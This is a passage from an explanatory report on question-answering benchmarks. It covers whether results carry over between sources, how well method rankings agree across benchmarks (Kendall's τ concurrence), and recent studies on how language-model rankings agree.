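| Search users (Natural Questions) | Remembering a repeated question, or spotting an unanswerable one from its form | Separate scores for repeated and new questions, or a question-only run |
| Forum users (ELI5) | Writing from memory and ignoring the documents | Replacing the documents with random ones |
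| Language model (the rebuilt DROP) | Finding an answer that the passage almost states | Comparing scores with human-written questions, as Gill and colleagues did |
| Any source with public texts | Knowing the passage, the fact or the answer already | Removing the passage, or replacing its names and numbers with invented ones |

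## Does a result from one source carry over to another?

A result can be about a system, meaning one trained program, or about a method for building systems, such as the network design behind BiDAF. A system's result carries over if the system scores as well on questions from another source. Shortcuts differ between sources, so a system that has learned the shortcuts in one benchmark may do badly on another. A method's result carries over if the method still outperforms others when researchers retrain them all on another benchmark.

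### Training on one benchmark and testing on another

In *MultiQA*, Talmor and Berant (2019) trained the 2018 language model BERT on 75,000 questions from one benchmark at a time and tested it on others. The table gives exact-match scores for four of the benchmarks. Paid workers wrote the questions in SQuAD and NewsQA, and quiz writers wrote those in TriviaQA and SearchQA.

| Trained on | Tested on SQuAD | NewsQA | TriviaQA | SearchQA |
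|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 78.0 | 31.8 | 37.8 | 8.4 |
| NewsQA | 60.4 | 46.0 | 37.6 | 10.1 |
| TriviaQA | 36.3 | 18.8 | 60.7 | 39.2 |
| SearchQA | 23.3 | 12.7 | 53.2 | 52.2 |

Systems' scores fell much less when the new benchmark's questions came from the same kind of writer. However, both quiz benchmarks in this experiment also used short extracts from Google results as passages, so the table alone can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the passages.

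TriviaQA allows a better comparison, because Talmor and Berant paired its questions with several sets of documents. A system trained on TriviaQA questions with Wikipedia articles scored 48.4 on the questions with Google extracts, 12.3 points below the system trained with those extracts. A system trained on SearchQA, which has different questions but the same kind of document, was 7.5 points below the system trained with the extracts. In this case the kind of document mattered more than which quiz the questions came from.

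Even with the best choice of training data from elsewhere, systems scored 31.5% lower on average than when trained on the target benchmark itself. The largest drop was on WikiHop, where a program builds the questions from a database without phrasing them as ordinary sentences. Systems trained elsewhere scored at most 12.6 on it. After further training on up to 15,000 WikiHop questions, the score rose to 50.5, so unfamiliarity with the form of the questions explains much of the low score.

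Mixing sources in training helped. A system trained on 15,000 questions from each of five benchmarks scored only 3.7% lower on average on unfamiliar benchmarks than one trained on the best single source. A larger version trained on all five had a token F1 of 73.1 on SQuAD paragraphs to which Jia and Liang had added misleading sentences, compared with 66.3 for the same model trained on SQuAD alone. A shortcut that works on only one source is presumably less useful to a system trained on five.

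### The same question method with new documents

Talmor and Berant compared existing benchmarks, which differ in many ways at once. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, changed only the documents. They repeated SQuAD's procedure, using the same instructions, web page and time limits and adjusting pay for inflation. Paid workers wrote questions about new Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. The researchers matched the passages to SQuAD's in length, then ran more than 100 systems from SQuAD's public ranking on the new questions.

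| Documents | Average drop for systems (token F1 out of 100) | Drop for people |
|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia articles | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The researchers tested themselves, practising on 500 questions and then answering about 1,000 from each set. They scored 95.1 on the original SQuAD questions, well above the 86.8 that Rajpurkar and colleagues had reported for paid workers. Systems that had beaten the reported human score on SQuAD had therefore beaten a rather low estimate of human performance. The researchers' scores fell nearly as much on new Wikipedia articles as on Amazon reviews, so the change in the type of document made little difference to them.

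The small drop on new Wikipedia articles also shows that years of competition on the same test questions had hardly inflated SQuAD's scores. The larger drops come from the change of documents, but Miller and colleagues could not identify what about the documents caused them. They sorted the answers by grammatical type and labelled 192 questions from each set by the reasoning required. Questions that needed world knowledge to recognise a rewording made up 20.3% of the Reddit sample and 8.3% of SQuAD's. But recalculating the scores for a different mix of question types explained almost none of the drop.

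The order of the systems changed much less than their scores. BERT-Large was eighth on both SQuAD and the Amazon questions, and a version of BiDAF moved from 93rd to 95th. XLNet, the best system on SQuAD, fell to fifth on Amazon. Someone choosing a system to read product reviews could have used the SQuAD ranking as a fair guide, but the SQuAD scores would have badly misled them about how often the system would be right.

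These systems date from 2016 to 2020, and nearly all were trained only on SQuAD. Miller and colleagues also tested some trained on six benchmarks. The best of these beat every system trained only on SQuAD on the Reddit and Amazon questions, but many of the others showed little improvement. A drop of 17 points therefore reflects narrow training as well as the change in documents.

### Do different passages lead to different questions?

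Miller and colleagues kept the format and method of SQuAD, where workers mostly ask for details. Workers have more freedom in a multiple-choice format, so the passage could have more influence on what they ask. For *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) paid workers to write 620 questions about passages from each of seven sources. Half of the workers wrote freely. The others had a model in the loop, as in DROP, and up to three attempts to write a question the model would get wrong.

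The researchers measured how hard a question is for machines by the gap between human accuracy and the average accuracy of eight models trained on RACE. The table covers the questions whose answers the checkers agreed on.

| Passage source | People | Average of eight models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest, simple children's stories | 95.8% | 74.7% | 21.1 |
| RACE, school English exams | 94.9% | 76.1% | 18.8 |
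| Wikipedia, science | 94.4% | 78.6% | 15.8 |
| ReClor, graduate admission exams | 93.2% | 78.5% | 14.8 |
| Project Gutenberg, older books | 90.3% | 78.4% | 11.9 |
| Wikipedia, arts | 91.5% | 80.2% | 11.2 |
| *Slate*, magazine articles | 91.8% | 80.8% | 11.0 |

Sugawara and colleagues expected harder passages to lead to harder questions, but the children's stories produced the largest gap. Neither the length of a passage nor the rarity of its words predicted the difficulty of its question, and a standard readability formula was only very weakly related to it. They conclude that the source has no significant effect on difficulty. But the gaps differ by up to 10 points between sources, so it is safer to say that harder passages did not lead to harder questions. The writing procedure made a clearer difference. The gap was 8.8 points when workers wrote freely and 21.5 when they had to write questions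 that a model would get wrong.

The passages did affect the kind of reasoning required. The researchers labelled 980 questions by hand and found these patterns:

- Passages from graduate exams and *Slate* led to more questions about logic.
- Opinionated or argumentative texts led to more questions about the author's attitude or the overall message, which were rare for Wikipedia.
- Stories led to more questions about when and where things happened.
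- Texts for children led to more questions about numbers when workers wrote freely.

Workers who had to write questions that a model would get wrong tended to resort to "how many" questions and general ones such as "Which of the following is correct?" A benchmark maker who wants questions about attitude therefore needs suitable documents as well as suitable writers. SQuAD has few such questions, perhaps partly because its passages come from Wikipedia.

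### Comparing methods across benchmarks

Researchers usually publish a method, and other people then train it on their own data. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, therefore trained and tested 20 methods from 2016 to 2020 separately on each of 32 benchmarks. They call the agreement between two benchmarks their concurrence, the degree to which both rank the same set of methods alike. In symbols, if P₁ and P₂ are a method's scores on benchmarks B₁ and B₂, then

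concurrence(B₁, B₂) = corr(P₁, P₂),

where the correlation runs over all the methods. The scores are exact match, and the correlation is either Pearson's r, which shows whether the scores lie near a straight line, or Kendall's τ, which depends only on their order. As a rough guide, they regard a τ above 0.8 as high.

Four of their methods serve as an example:

| Method | SQuAD | DROP |
|---|---|---|
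| BiDAF | 67.4 | 51.4 |
| MnemonicReader | 73.0 | 57.0 |
| BERT (base) | 81.5 | 52.6 |
| ALBERT (xxlarge) | 89.1 | 78.6 |

BERT scores higher than MnemonicReader on SQuAD but lower on DROP. The other five model pairs are in the same order on both benchmarks, so Kendall's τ is 0.67. The reversal lowers τ by the same amount whether the scores differ by one point or twenty.

Across all 20 methods, the SQuAD ranking had a τ of 0.87 with the NewsQA ranking, 0.84 with Natural Questions and 0.77 with DROP. When Liu and colleagues trained the methods on only 10,000 SQuAD questions instead of about 88,000, the τ between the two SQuAD rankings was also 0.87. Switching to NewsQA, which has news articles and question writers who had not seen the text, changed the ranking no more than using less SQuAD data.

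Several cloze benchmarks agreed with SQuAD just as well, even though programs made their questions by deleting words. SQuAD's τ was 0.88 with the name questions of the Children's Book Test, 0.85 with LAMBADA, 0.82 with CNN and 0.79 with ReCoRD.

### How much of the agreement comes from one big improvement?

Half of the 20 methods start from a model pre-trained on large amounts of general text, such as BERT. The other ten are older designs that learn mostly from the benchmark. On SQuAD, the older methods score between 64.9 and 73.0 and the pre-trained ones between 81.5 and 89.1. Of the 190 pairs of methods, 100 consist of one older and one pre-trained method, and almost any sensible benchmark will rank the pre-trained one higher. If two benchmarks agreed on those 100 pairs and matched only as often as chance on the other 90, τ would still be about 100/190 = 0.53.

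Calculating τ separately within each half, from the scores that Liu and colleagues published, removes this effect.

| Benchmark compared with SQuAD | All 20 methods | Ten older methods | Ten pre-trained methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| NewsQA | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| LAMBADA | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Natural Questions | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| CNN | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
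| ReCoRD | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| DROP | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.82 |

Agreement among the pre-trained methods alone is still good, so the finding doesn't depend only on the gains from pre-training. Agreement among the older methods is much weaker. Some of that weakness is noise, since the older methods all score within 3.4 points of each other on Natural Questions. But a researcher in 2017 who used SQuAD to choose between two similar designs would have had much less reason to expect the choice to hold on other benchmarks than a τ of 0.84 suggests.

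DROP's low figure is partly due to the smaller BERT model, which did worse on DROP than eight of the older methods and is involved in eight of the 22 disagreements with SQuAD. The figure also covers only questions answered by a span of the passage, because the 20 methods can only copy text from the passage. It therefore excludes the arithmetic questions whose answers are not in the text, which DROP was mainly created to test.

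### CNN, ReCoRD and bAbI

Liu and colleagues trace CNN's weaker agreement to two versions of one method, DocumentReader, that did unusually badly on it. They suspect DocumentReader's designers had fitted it to SQuAD. For example, the original program replaced every word missing from a standard vocabulary with the same "unknown" symbol. This does little harm on SQuAD, but on CNN it merges many of the codes for people and places, so the program can't distinguish the possible answers. Even after the researchers corrected this fault, the method did worse than the others.

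ReCoRD's weak agreement with SQuAD probably comes from its filter. Its makers removed the questions that a strong 2018 model without pre-training could answer. Weaker methods all scored between 29 and 39 on the remaining questions, and their ranking had little relation to their ranking on SQuAD. The pre-trained methods, which were better than the filtering model, ranked in much the same order on both benchmarks. Filtering with a model can therefore make a benchmark useless for comparing methods weaker than that model.

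Rankings of methods on SQuAD did not carry over to bAbI, the simulated world of people and objects. Liu and colleagues used 11 of bAbI's 20 tasks, with 900 training questions each. On most tasks, a method either solved nearly everything or did little better than guess. BiDAF++, one of the weaker methods on SQuAD, scored 100 on a task that requires three facts from the story, while SpanBERT (large), the second-best method on SQuAD, scored 9. With 9,000 training questions, nearly every method got nearly everything right, which left no ranking to compare.

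The 32 benchmarks take their questions from paid workers, one search log and programs that delete words. None uses exam, quiz or forum questions, so the good agreement among them does not show that RACE, which uses exam questions, would have ranked the methods the same way.

### Agreement without reading

Two benchmarks can rank methods alike without measuring the same thing. The question source may therefore still matter, even though concurrence was high among benchmarks whose questions came from workers who saw the passage, workers who did not, and Google users. Liu and colleagues built an example with a program that strung together facts from Wikidata, a public database, into passages such as "Mae Jemison birthplace Decatur". The program made each question by removing one element of a fact, and used other names for some of the people and relations. The passages contain no proper sentences,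 yet the published scores give a τ of 0.86 with SQuAD, almost the same as NewsQA's.

This benchmark ranks methods much as SQuAD does, although it doesn't test the reading of news or encyclopedia articles. The rankings are similar because both benchmarks reward matching a phrase in the question with a differently worded phrase in the passage. An even cruder benchmark, with random words for passages and scrambled extracts for questions, ranked the older methods much as SQuAD did, but not the pre-trained ones. FusionNet, an older method, scored 64.7 on it, while the large version of RoBERTa, a pre-trained method, scored 0.5.

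Liu and colleagues suggest that nearly all the benchmarks require working out who did what to whom, or that methods that improve at this also improve at other things. The sources could differ in every other respect under either explanation. A developer cannot tell from a τ of 0.84 between SQuAD and Natural Questions how many search queries a system will answer correctly, whether it recognises an unanswerable question, or whether it uses the passage at all.

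The size of an improvement depends on the benchmark. Replacing BiDAF with ALBERT (xxlarge) raised the exact-match score by 10 points on CNN, 15 on Natural Questions, 22 on SQuAD and 51 on ReCoRD. ALBERT did better on all four, but the case for calling it "much better at reading" depends on which one is cited.

### Language models without training on the benchmark

Liu and colleagues trained every method on every benchmark, so each method could learn the patterns in a source's questions and answers before the test. Researchers now usually test a language model with instructions alone, so it may do worse on a source whose answer style it has to guess. Ranking finished models also differs from ranking methods. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 bear on whether benchmarks still agree in how they rank such models, although none repeats Liu and colleagues' experiment on reading benchmarks.

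Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks without giving them any example questions. They grouped the benchmarks by the ability each is supposed to measure, such as comprehension, reasoning or knowledge. Models that ranked high in one group generally ranked high in the others, and the rankings agreed about as well between groups as within them. These results fit the high concurrence of the older methods. They also support the warning from the Wikidata benchmark, because if a reading test and a knowledge test rank models alike, agreement between two reading tests is weak evidence that either measures reading. Desai and colleagues note that a single general ability may drive most of these scores.

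Sharing a score format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than sharing the ability they were supposed to measure, with weights of 0.275 and 0.138 in a statistical model that included both. The three formats were multiple choice, free text that must match a reference exactly, and free text graded by a language model. Question source and score format often go together, since exam questions usually come with options and forum questions with long answers. A disagreement between two benchmarks that seems to come from who asked the questions may therefore come from how the answers were scored.

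Desai and colleagues excluded BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions from Google users, because the best model scored less than 5 points out of 100 above the median one. Such a benchmark cannot rank strong models, whatever its questions are like. They also excluded four benchmarks scored by exact matching. On those four, their model rankings had an average correlation of 0.25 with the rankings from HELM, an earlier evaluation project, compared with 0.74 on ten other benchmarks. HELM's prompts included example answers, which show a model the expected form. Only three models appeared in both projects, so these correlations are rough, but they suggest that a model's rank on a free-text benchmark can depend on whether it was shown the answer style. Older methods avoided this problem because they were trained on each benchmark.

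*Benchmark^2* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models on 15 benchmarks. DROP was the only reading-comprehension test among them, yet its average τ with four other reasoning benchmarks, including one on science and one on common sense, was 0.71, not far below the 0.77 between DROP and SQuAD in the older experiment. The models ranged in size from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and such large differences make similar rankings more likely, as the jump to pre-training did for the older methods.

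Agreement is less reliable for narrower comparisons. *BenchBrowser* (2026) collects questions on the same kind of task from different benchmarks and checks whether models rank similarly on each set. The rankings matched closely for some tasks and were partly reversed for others. The tasks include programming and creative writing, so this is only indirect evidence about reading. However, model rankings also changed in some of the experiments with machine-written reading questions.

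People's opinions of models don't always match benchmark scores either. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing* (2025) compared benchmark scores with human ratings and found strong agreement overall. However, ratings for open question answering did not correlate with most of the benchmarks, even though some of those benchmarks test open question answering. Each correlation uses only four average scores, too few to establish that the benchmarks fail to predict what people think of a model's answers.
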